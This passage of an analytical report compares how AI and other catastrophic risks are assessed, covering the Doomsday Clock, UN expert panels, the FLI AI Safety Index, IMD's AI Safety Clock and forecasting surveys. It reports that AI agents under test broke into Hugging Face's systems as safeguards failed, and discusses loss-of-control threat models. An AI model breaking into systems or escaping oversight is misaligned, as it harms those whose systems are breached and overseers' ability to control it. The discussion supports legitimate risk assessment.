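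The preliminary report came out in July 2026. The United Nations called it the panel's first output and announced that regular assessments and shorter thematic briefs would follow. The first brief appeared on 21 September in an advance unedited version. It concerned an attack about two months earlier, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The climate panel, by contrast, takes several years to produce each full assessment.

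Much of the brief fits the mandate. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the panel explains why better planning skills can make an AI system with the wrong goal more dangerous, and lists the layers of protection that failed together. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief neither predicts a severe loss of human control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

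But parts of the release are hard to reconcile with the mandate. It makes an evaluation when it calls one concern "insidious and grave". It also quotes a recommendation, though a very general one, from panel member Qinghua Lu: "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The dpa-AFX wire story put the recommendation in its headline, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Lu did not say which safeguards, or who should pay for them, so she took no side in any dispute about regulation. The clock's board is much more specific when it asks Congress to reverse a president's energy policy.

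At the United Nations, the scientists report their findings and Secretary-General António Guterres gives the advice. At the launch of the preliminary report, he said that "the science is here" and then told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). When the brief came out in September, he welcomed a declaration by 22 countries that AI must remain under human control. The two roles are more clearly separated than at the Bulletin, where members of the board that chose the Clock's setting also call on governments and citizens to act. However, Guterres urged governments to act at the scientists' own launch, so people watching the broadcast may have remembered the findings and the advice as a single message.

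Some of the panel's members have also criticized alarmist language. On the day of the brief, Joelle Barral warned against "investing in fear", and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa objected to turning AI risk into ideology. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes his argument that if scientists shout, "someone else can also shout very loudly". Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which develops the kind of system the panel assesses, so she has an interest in a calmer debate. Bengio's caution carries more weight because he has no such interest and has warned about the dangers of AI for years.

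### A nuclear panel with a narrower question

The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on nuclear war, the Bulletin's original subject. The General Assembly asked it to examine the physical effects and social consequences of such a war, from the first days to decades later and from one district to the whole planet. The subjects include climate, radiation, public health, farming and the world economy. The panel is to publish a comprehensive report, draw key conclusions and identify gaps in research. It was not asked to estimate how likely a nuclear war is or to say how to prevent one.

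The UN General Assembly created its panel on the effects of nuclear war on 24 December 2024 and will receive the panel's report in 2027, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office (*Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The United Nations says the panel has 21 members and that the last UN study of this kind was in 1988. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference* (2026) describes a consultation the members held with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026.

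A body that studies only the effects of nuclear war avoids the theories of deterrence that cause the clock's board so much trouble, because soot blocks sunlight regardless of who fired first. Choosing to study those effects was still a political act. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, while the United States and most other nuclear states abstained and China voted in favour. A government that relies on nuclear weapons could object that a study of the damage they would do in a war is incomplete without a study of the wars they may have prevented.

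One member has already gone beyond the mandate when speaking to reporters. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings, as hoping to "influence nuclear states" by proving scientifically that a nuclear war would annihilate humanity. He added that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible unless states give up deterrence. In the first remark, he assumes a result that the panel will not report until 2027. The second is a policy claim that no finding on the effects of nuclear war could establish. Supporters of deterrence already agree that such a war would be terrible, since their theory depends on leaders fearing one.

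His remarks show that a mandate restricts what a panel publishes far more effectively than what its members say. The remarks do not make the panel's work unreliable, because twenty other members and seven working groups will examine the evidence.

### Outside graders for a campaigning publisher

The Future of Life Institute resembles the Bulletin more closely than any of these official bodies does. It is a non-profit that campaigns on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful systems. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" next to a button marked "Take action". It also publishes a report card on AI companies, and outside experts decide the grades.

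The latest edition is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The grading has several steps:

1. The institute's staff choose the companies and 37 indicators of safe practice, arranged in six categories. This time there were nine companies.
2. Staff collect public evidence on each indicator and send the companies a survey. Five of the nine replied.
3. Seven reviewers, chosen by the institute, each grade the companies in the categories they know best. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
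4. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each category, then averages the six categories to produce an overall grade.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. The procedure is better documented than the clock's. Readers can see the evidence the reviewers saw, and 35 of the 37 indicators are the same as in the previous edition. Each category has its own grade, so readers can see when a company is good at publishing information but poorly prepared for extreme risks. As with the clock, though, readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

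The split between publisher and graders has three weaknesses. The first is that the institute chooses the questions. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for declining to join the publisher's campaign. If reviewers gave all ten indicators in that category equal weight, this one would decide a sixtieth of the overall grade. The difference between an F and an A on it would be worth 0.07 points, which is very little but more than the 0.04 by which Anthropic missed a B-.

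The institute also chooses the reviewers. It picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and most are professors. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) calls the seven "outside reviewers". They do not work for the institute, but they could still share its goals.

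The graders are also invited to add recommendations to their grades, and the published index includes, for example, a recommendation that Anthropic restore its earlier commitments to pause development. The design therefore separates the graders from the organisation that campaigns, but the graders still give advice as well as grades.

In the summary of the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute called the index impartial and also said openly that it aimed at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The two are compatible if the pressure comes from accurate grades. Published restaurant inspection scores also put pressure on kitchens, and diners would object only if an inspector marked a kitchen down for not supporting a policy he favored.

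### The Department of Energy's climate report

Government officials who sponsor assessments, like campaigners, can have a policy to promote. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who wanted to expand fossil fuel production, chose five researchers to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the United States. All five were known for doubting mainstream conclusions about the seriousness of climate change. The Department of Energy released their report that July, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars, and the agency cited the new report in its proposal.

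Wright wrote in the foreword that he had not controlled the authors' conclusions. That may well be true, since he could shape the conclusions by choosing the authors. More than 85 climate scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, arguing that the authors had used evidence selectively and misrepresented published research. The National Academies concluded in their own study in September that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger.

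The report contained few direct recommendations, so a rule against them would hardly have changed it. It influenced policy through assessments, such as the claim that American measures to cut emissions would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. Much the same is true of any single measure in almost any country, because the climate responds to total global emissions. A reader who learns only about the American effect will probably conclude that cutting emissions is pointless, even if the report does not state this.

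The US Federal Advisory Committee Act guards against this kind of selection by requiring groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and to meet in public. Environmental organisations sued under the act, the department disbanded the group, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in setting it up. The act does not apply to the Bulletin, which is a private organisation, so nothing obliges it to balance its board. The board's lack of Republican appointees would be easier to defend if the Bulletin had sought balance.

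### Who decides what counts as science

All these rules depend on someone being able to tell where science ends. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn doubted that science has a natural boundary. In a 1983 article on what he called boundary-work, he showed that scientists draw the line in different places depending on whom they want to keep out. His main example was John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian Britain who sought public support for science by describing it in two ways, both partly true. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with the work of engineers.

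Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, applied the idea to regulation. Whether a question is called scientific or policy determines whether scientists or officials have the authority to answer it. This helps explain why an industry group wanted an independent science panel in the years before the Red Book, since companies expected scientists to demand more proof than regulators did before restricting a chemical. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff studied the committees that advise American regulators on science. She found that advice carried most weight when advisers and officials could negotiate which questions each would answer, and that attempts to fix a strict line in advance tended to provoke new disputes about where it should be.

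Both sides in the argument over the clock do boundary-work. Lawrence Krauss wrote that the board's recommendations were "public policy, not science", which put arms talks outside science. David Titley said that the physics of the carbon cycle was neither liberal nor conservative, which lent the authority of physics to a statement that went on to discuss energy policy.

A line between assessment and advice can be useful even if it is negotiated, so Gieryn and Jasanoff's work gives the Bulletin no reason to do without one. Countries also negotiate their borders, and once they have agreed on one, people can tell whether an army has crossed it. Lu's remark about safeguards is easy to question because her panel has a written rule against prescribing policy. The clock's board has never adopted such a rule, so nobody can accuse it of breaking one.

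### What each design would change in the clock's procedure

The Science and Security Board discusses the evidence, chooses a time, gives its reasons and recommends remedies. Some of its members then present the result to the press. Each design would change a different step in this process.

| Design | Change to the yearly procedure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Red Book's two tasks | The board finishes a written assessment, with its disputed inferences marked, and has outsiders review it before anyone discusses remedies | More work each year |
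| The climate panel's rule | The board replaces each "should" with an "if", and members approve the statement line by line | Blander text and omissions |
| The AI panels' mandates | The board reports its disagreements, recommends nothing and issues short briefs after major events | A warning without remedies |
| The nuclear panel's question | A separate group reports how bad each catastrophe would be, and the board judges only how likely it is | Somebody still has to combine the two |
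| The AI index's outside graders | Reviewers grade each danger separately, and the Bulletin publishes the grades and campaigns under its own name | The Bulletin still picks the reviewers and the questions |

Guidelines like the Red Book's would probably help readers most. Before the year began, the board could write down how it would treat recurring kinds of evidence, such as a border clash between nuclear powers, an expired treaty or a president's threats. It would need to allow exceptions for new dangers, as the Red Book's committee did for unusual scientific evidence, and explain each exception. Readers could then tell which Clock settings followed the same rules.

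Governments could not approve the clock statement as they approve climate summaries, because Russia and the United States would each strike out the passages about themselves. The board's eighteen members could approve it instead. If each member had a 1 percent chance of objecting to any given sentence, 83 percent of sentences would survive unchanged, compared with 14 percent if 195 governments each had the same chance of objecting. The procedure would achieve little if all eighteen members thought alike, so the board would need one or two who favoured missile defence.

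A ban on recommendations would weaken the Clock's message more than the other changes would, given the evidence that frightening messages work better when they tell people what they can do. The Bulletin could limit this effect by letting someone else give the advice, as Guterres does for the UN's AI panel. Its president could publish a list of remedies a week after the announcement, under her own name rather than the board's. Readers would then know whose opinion it was, though fewer people would read it.

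Outside graders would suit the Bulletin's structure, because its governing board could run the campaigns while experts did the judging. The Bulletin would have to keep its own policy positions out of the questions. It could ask how many interceptors a government had deployed and how its rivals had responded, so that reviewers who disagreed about deterrence could work from the same answers. Asking whether a government had cancelled its missile defences would give a bad score to any government that kept them. The Bulletin could also ask national academies in several countries to nominate some of the reviewers, so that it did not choose them all itself.

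## How the Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock count AI

The Bulletin's board counts artificial intelligence as one danger among several, mostly because of how it could affect the others. IMD built its AI Safety Clock around the single danger that AI systems will escape human control. The board does not discuss that danger in its January 2026 statement.

### AI in the statements up to 2025

The Doomsday Clock counts AI among the new technologies that the Bulletin began considering in 2007 and now calls disruptive technologies. By 2020 the board was warning about autonomous weapons that could kill without human supervision and about the use of AI in military command systems.

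After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the board had to consider whether AI alone might end civilisation. In its January 2024 statement, the board reported that some respected experts feared this and others thought the fear distracted from present harms, but it did not take a side. The next month, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential", in remarks quoted by Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. She added that the board was not yet convinced that AI was more than a tool people still controlled.

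The Doomsday Clock stayed at 90 seconds to midnight in January 2024 despite growing concern about AI, according to Tech.co's *What Is the Doomsday Clock and How Is AI Impacting It?* The board moved it one second closer in 2025, partly because of AI and disinformation, according to The Daily Climate's *We're 89 seconds from midnight*. The Bulletin's 2026 announcement, reposted by ZNetwork, again listed AI among the major factors.

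Mawson (2026), a South African news report on that announcement, was headlined *'AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight'*. The board did not weight its reasons, so it is unclear how much of the four-second change, if any, was due to AI.

### The three routes in the 2026 statement

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described three ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe in 2026:

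- People could use it to design new pathogens against which humans have no effective defence.
- The United States, Russia and China are building it into their armed forces, and it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons.
- It could spread false information faster and so undermine the public discussion needed to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

All three work through some other danger, so AI is mainly a threat multiplier, meaning that it makes other dangers worse whether or not it is a catastrophic danger itself. The pathogen case fits least well because an untreatable disease would be a new danger, not just a worse version of an old one, though a person would still have to make and release it.

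The board left open the possibility that AI could be a catastrophic danger of its own and not only a multiplier, but it did not describe how that would happen. Its opening paragraph lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "apocalyptic dangers". The board also wrote that the rise of autocracies "is not in itself an existential threat", but it made no such statement about AI.

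The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' longer technology page, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), is more careful than the main statement on two of the routes. The board attributed the worry about pathogens to "some researchers", whereas in the main statement it presented the threat as its own finding. It also separated military uses by risk, describing planning and logistics as "relatively benign" but command and control as possibly problematic, above all for nuclear weapons. It cited the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might become part of the systems that inform the decision.

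Daniel Holz, the board's chair, told Shapira in February 2026 that the dangers are hard to separate. He asked whether it would be a nuclear or an AI catastrophe if an AI system in a nuclear command centre hallucinated an attack and civilisation ended. For climate change, he prefers to compare a world with the danger to one without it, and the same test works for AI. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1 percent without AI in command systems and 1.3 percent with it, AI would be responsible for 0.3 percentage points of the risk, although nuclear weapons would cause all the deaths.

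Under the test, the board must also count any risk that AI removes. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from the pro-growth newsletter by fasterplease, argues that the Bulletin treats AI "primarily as a threat multiplier" and discounts its potential benefits, such as balancing electricity grids and improving batteries. That is a fair criticism of the main statement, which mentions no benefits of AI, but the board did credit AI on the technology page with more accurate predictions of protein structure.

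### Loss of control

Neither the main statement nor the technology page discusses whether people might lose control of AI systems. The board came closest when it warned against "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems", but there it meant officers trusting a system that they cannot inspect but that would still be doing what they asked.

Shapira challenged Holz about the omission. Holz replied, "We may not explicitly list it," but said the board discusses the problem and that it is one reason the board calls AI a growing concern. He expected later statements to be more specific. His own estimate was a 10 to 20 percent chance by 2050, with large uncertainty.

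Holz gave that figure when Shapira asked about losing control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. He said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen next. Shapira later described the estimate as a chance of AI killing everybody, which is more than Holz had claimed.

Spread evenly over 24 years, Holz's estimate comes to between 0.4 and 0.9 percent a year. The median nuclear expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of a nuclear war with more than ten million deaths at about 0.24 percent a year. The events are too different for a direct comparison, and Holz thinks nuclear war is much more likely than those experts did. But Holz, who chairs the board, considers loss of control a large danger. So does Jon Wolfsthal, another member, who publicly praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a "compelling case" that superhuman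 AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity.

Holz offered two explanations for what the board emphasises. Its members look mainly at the past year and try to avoid predictions. They can also base estimates of nuclear risk on history, while a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI. These are good reasons for caution, but the board did not apply them to mirror life, which got a full paragraph in 2026 even though nobody has built a mirror bacterium. Disagreement among the members would explain the silence better, since Holz says they reach the clock's setting by discussion and consensus, though he did not say that they disagreed.

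### The revoked executive order

The main statement's AI passages move from assessment to evaluation when they discuss an American policy. The board wrote that the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety, "reflecting a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". The revocation itself is a verifiable fact. Mawson reports that President Trump cancelled the order, which Joe Biden had signed in October 2023, within hours of taking office in January 2025. Trump replaced it with one intended to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

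"Dangerous" is harder to check. The board did not say what the order had been preventing, which it would have to do to show that the revocation raised the risk of catastrophe. A supporter of the new policy could accept every fact in the sentence and still argue that the old order slowed useful research without making anyone safer.

On the technology page, the board made the same point without the word "dangerous" and added that other major powers have the same priorities. It left that qualification out of the main statement, where it blamed only the United States.

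The board recommended that governments cooperate against the use of AI to create biological threats, and that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command. Holz told Shapira that the board also talks about regulation and guardrails in general. On the technology page, the board called for "appropriate governance" of AI and social media, but its aim was reliable public information. None of this advice concerns how companies should keep control of the systems they build.

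### What the Bulletin's people have said since January 2026

In July a group of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. More than a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome on 16 July, according to the Bulletin article *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). The assembly warned that combining the two technologies is eroding human control over decisions on which human survival depends. It also urged leaders to halt both arms races and called on the public to mobilise, so it combined an assessment with a recommendation and a call to campaign. The assembly was separate from the Science and Security Board, and its declaration does not affect the clock's setting.

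Holz spoke more strongly about AI in September. *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays an American interview of 25 September in which he called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it with the power of the atom. Asked about researchers who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 10 percent, he welcomed the world's being able to discuss such risks at last. In February he had told Shapira that the board treats all its dangers equally, which is compatible with his September remarks because all of those dangers could be urgent.

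The Bulletin returned to the threat-multiplier view on 2 October with *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin (2026). The article begins with the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that people in the industry believe superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Slovic and Lin respond that present systems could already help cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge.

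Their argument begins with a human weakness they call psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. They cite an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, others two million. Support was 31.6 percent for the smaller strike and 27.6 percent for the larger, although the larger would kill twenty times as many people.

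The researchers then showed everyone both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information is not enough to protect leaders from bad judgement. AI adds to the pressure by delivering warnings and images faster than anyone can absorb, and some will be false or lack context. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that restrain leaders even when AI increases the pressure to act.

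The experiment supports the first half of this argument, about human judgement, although it surveyed members of the public rather than presidents with advisers. The second half, about AI worsening a leader's decision, is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it did not involve AI.

Events since January have also weakened one of Holz's reasons for caution. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and because this is an event rather than a prediction, a board that judges the past year can count it in January 2027.

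### How the AI Safety Clock works

IMD's clock is based on the danger that the Bulletin's board left out. Its midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could seriously harm humanity. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the project's main page, adds that the uncontrolled kind would act without human oversight and could carry out physical tasks.

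The school follows three dimensions of AI progress:

- Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems.
- Autonomy is how far it can act without human input.
- Execution is its ability to affect the world, for example through robots, power grids or weapons.

IMD gives the example of an AI system sophisticated enough to find weaknesses in financial markets and autonomous enough to exploit them without anyone knowing. IMD considers the risk limited if the system has no means of acting on the world.

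IMD also factors regulation into its clock, tracking laws, voluntary guidelines and AI companies' safety policies. Michael Wade, the professor who directs the project, says effective regulation could slow the clock or even reverse it. Counting a policy as evidence requires a theory of what the policy will do, which is the same problem the Bulletin faces with the Golden Dome.

IMD gets its information from what it calls a proprietary dashboard, which follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Staff add desk research and expert opinion, then choose a reading. The table summarizes the readings and the reasons for them from IMD (2025) and IMD (2026).

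| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models, with little physical reach |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own; Chinese models; ties with defence |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models, more agents, American deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents in large companies, AI weapons |
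| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, more agents, military use |

In the eighteen months to March 2026, the date of its latest reading, the AI Safety Clock moved eleven minutes closer to midnight and never moved back. At that pace it would reach midnight in about September 2028, though this is an extrapolation and not a forecast. IMD describes the clock as a signal of trends, not a prediction of dates, but has not explained what else a minute stands for.

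The two clocks overlap on military AI. In its March 2026 reasons, IMD cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated nuclear crises. The Bulletin's board would treat such a result as evidence about nuclear war. IMD counts it towards the danger of uncontrolled AI, although a model that recommends a nuclear strike to a general is still under human control.

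### What an outsider could reproduce

An outsider could collect much of the same news, sort it under the three dimensions and check IMD's facts. Most people who did so would probably agree that AI became more capable and more independent between 2024 and 2026. But they could not reproduce the starting point of 29 minutes or the size of any move, because IMD has not published a scoring rule, weights or its experts' individual judgements.

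Different ways of combining the dimensions give very different results. Suppose an AI system scores 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 9 for autonomy and 1 for execution. If IMD averages the scores, doubling the execution score raises the overall score by about 5 percent. If it multiplies them, the overall score doubles. IMD has said that a system unable to act poses only a limited risk, which suggests multiplication, but it has not said which method it uses.

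Some of the published reasoning is also inconsistent. In September 2025, IMD justified its largest move partly by reporting that AI agents had moved from experimentation to mainstream deployment. In March 2026, it described the same change as the defining shift of the previous six months. Agents may well have spread further in that time, but without a measure of deployment, readers can't tell whether IMD counted one development twice.

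IMD also sorts developments loosely. Its table for the clock's first year puts deregulation under execution, which is meant to measure what AI can do in the physical world. Its March 2026 article includes job cuts at Amazon and the effect of AI on women's employment, though it is hard to see how either brings uncontrolled AI closer. The article also reports that the European Union had begun enforcing its AI law while the United States moved to block state regulation. IMD did not say whether, or by how much, the European law kept the clock's hand further from midnight.

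IMD contrasts its approach with well-known predictions about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent chance of human extinction within thirty years without strict regulation. It calls these predictions "speculative opinions based solely on subjective assessments". Hinton's figure is subjective, but it specifies an event, a period and a condition, which the AI Safety Clock does not, although it draws on far more data.

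### "Dictate policy" and "influence policy"

On the same page, IMD says that the clock aims to inform and stimulate discussion "rather than dictate policy", and that the project aims to "influence policy" through mainstream media. The two statements are consistent, because a business school could not dictate policy anyway, and people who publish warnings hope to influence others.

A promise not to recommend policies would be more useful, but IMD could not honestly make it, because it does recommend them, though much more vaguely than the Bulletin. It writes of "the critical role of robust regulations" and says that AI needs a global solution for which everyone involved must act quickly. In September 2025 it warned that the clock's hands would probably keep moving forward without stronger safeguards and collective action. IMD is open about wanting to influence policy, so this is not stealth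 advocacy, but a reader who saw only the disclaimer would expect a more neutral publication. The school also advertises AI courses for executives on the same page, so it benefits from public attention to AI whatever the clock shows.

### The two clocks compared

| | Doomsday Clock | AI Safety Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of midnight | The end of civilisation through technologies people have made | The point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do serious harm |
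| Who decides | A named board of eighteen experts | An IMD research centre, drawing on experts it does not list |
| What counts as evidence | Events and policies concerning nuclear weapons, climate, biology and technology | News and reports on AI's abilities, regulation and company policies |
| How often it is updated | Every January | At irregular intervals of two to seven months so far |
| Recommendations | A list of specific actions, mostly for governments | General calls for regulation and safeguards |

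The readings of 85 seconds on the Doomsday Clock and 18 minutes on the AI Safety Clock are not evidence that AI is the smaller danger. The Doomsday Clock already includes AI, and its midnight represents the catastrophe itself. The AI Safety Clock would reach midnight as soon as serious harm became possible, perhaps years before any harm occurred.

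## Whether AI risk belongs in a combined indicator

The Bulletin's board counts AI mainly for its effect on other dangers, and IMD gives it a clock of its own. A combined indicator, which merges several dangers into a single reading, could also leave AI out or count it as a danger in its own right. The case for counting it this way is fairly strong, but adding it to a single-number clock would make the clock harder to interpret.

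### Four ways to treat AI

The options differ in which events can move the clock's hand. The table compares them using two hypothetical events: an army connects an AI system to its missile-warning radar, and a company loses control of an AI system for a week.

| Option | AI in missile warning | A week's loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Leave AI out | Ignored | Ignored |
| Count it only as a threat multiplier | Counts towards nuclear danger | Counts only if it makes another danger worse |
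| Count it as a danger in its own right | Counts towards nuclear danger | Counts as evidence of a further danger |
| Give it a separate indicator | Somebody must decide which indicator it moves | Moves only the AI indicator |

Leaving AI out of a combined indicator is the hardest option to defend. If a general relies on an AI system to detect incoming missiles, the system's mistakes affect the chance of nuclear war just as a faulty radar's would. A board that ignored those mistakes would misjudge the danger it has tracked since the 1940s. The main dispute is whether to also count catastrophes that AI might cause without nuclear weapons or any other danger already included.

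### The argument for inclusion

The argument for counting AI in its own right has three premises:

1. The clock tracks man-made threats to civilisation.
2. AI may be such a threat.
3. An indicator that omits a serious danger misleads the people who rely on it.

The first premise is the Bulletin's own description of the clock. The second has support from people who know the technology well. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recalls that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the leading American laboratories, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be taken as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The laboratory heads have commercial interests in how people see AI. Talk of extinction serves those interests by making their products sound powerful, but it also works against them by inviting regulation.

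However, "may be" is an easy standard to meet when a survey defines catastrophe loosely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than 100 billion dollars. A bad hurricane can cost that much, and it would not be a reason to move the Doomsday Clock to midnight.

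The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a definition much closer to the clock's. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the median in the rapid case was 15 percent. If these experts are even roughly right, AI is too large a danger for an indicator of man-made catastrophe to leave out.

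The third premise depends on what an indicator claims to cover. If the Bulletin said that its clock covered only nuclear war, it could leave out runaway AI without misleading anyone. But Daniel Holz, the board's chair, told Shapira that the 2026 setting means the world is closer than ever to "the end of humanity by our own hand". Nobody can know whether that is true without considering every serious way people might end humanity.

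The argument is therefore a valid objection to the Doomsday Clock as its chair describes it, but it does not show that every risk indicator needs to include AI. The Bulletin could also answer the objection by narrowing its claim about the Clock.

### What the forecasters disagreed about

Opponents of inclusion argue that experts disagree too much about AI for a board to speak on their behalf. The best early evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

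*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement about AI. The table gives the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The estimates in the first two rows come from experts on that row's subject.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
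|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and most alike on nuclear war. This compares their estimates in percentage points, and by that measure the gap on AI is more than five times as wide as the gap on nuclear war. As ratios, the two gaps are almost the same, since experts thought extinction from either cause seven or eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The gap in percentage points is wider for AI mostly because both groups thought AI the more likely cause.

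Ratios are usually better than differences for comparing very small probabilities. Estimates of 0.001 percent and 0.1 percent are only about 0.1 percentage points apart, but the second implies a hundred times as much danger. So a board that excluded AI because experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction would have nearly as much reason to exclude nuclear war.

A defender of a purely nuclear clock can reasonably reply that midnight on the Doomsday Clock represents the end of civilisation, which some people might survive, and that the experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely about nuclear wars short of extinction. The experts' probability of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 was less than twice the superforecasters'. Much of their disagreement about nuclear extinction must therefore have been about whether a terrible war would kill everyone.

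The disagreement also seems to come partly from participants' general outlook. Those who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. That weakens the case for singling out AI, since a pessimistic panel would raise every part of a combined indicator.

Neither group was a fair sample of the people who study these dangers. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants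 because they were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. Nobody had tested that, and the doubt applies equally to the nuclear and AI figures.

### Later results

The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI figures are now mainly of historical interest. Thirty-eight of its shorter-range questions have since been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI tests, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

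The other questions give reason to doubt that the experts' accuracy on AI progress extends to extinction. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Experts may expect too much of their own fields, which happened to help them with AI. Across all the settled questions, participants' accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought the century would be.

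In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had a smaller group discuss AI risk for longer. It recruited eleven people who were sceptical about the risk and eleven who were worried, and the discussion lasted eight weeks. The median worried participant gave a 32 percent chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1 percent. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried participants, so the gap shows how far apart informed people can be, not how opinion divides among AI researchers in general.

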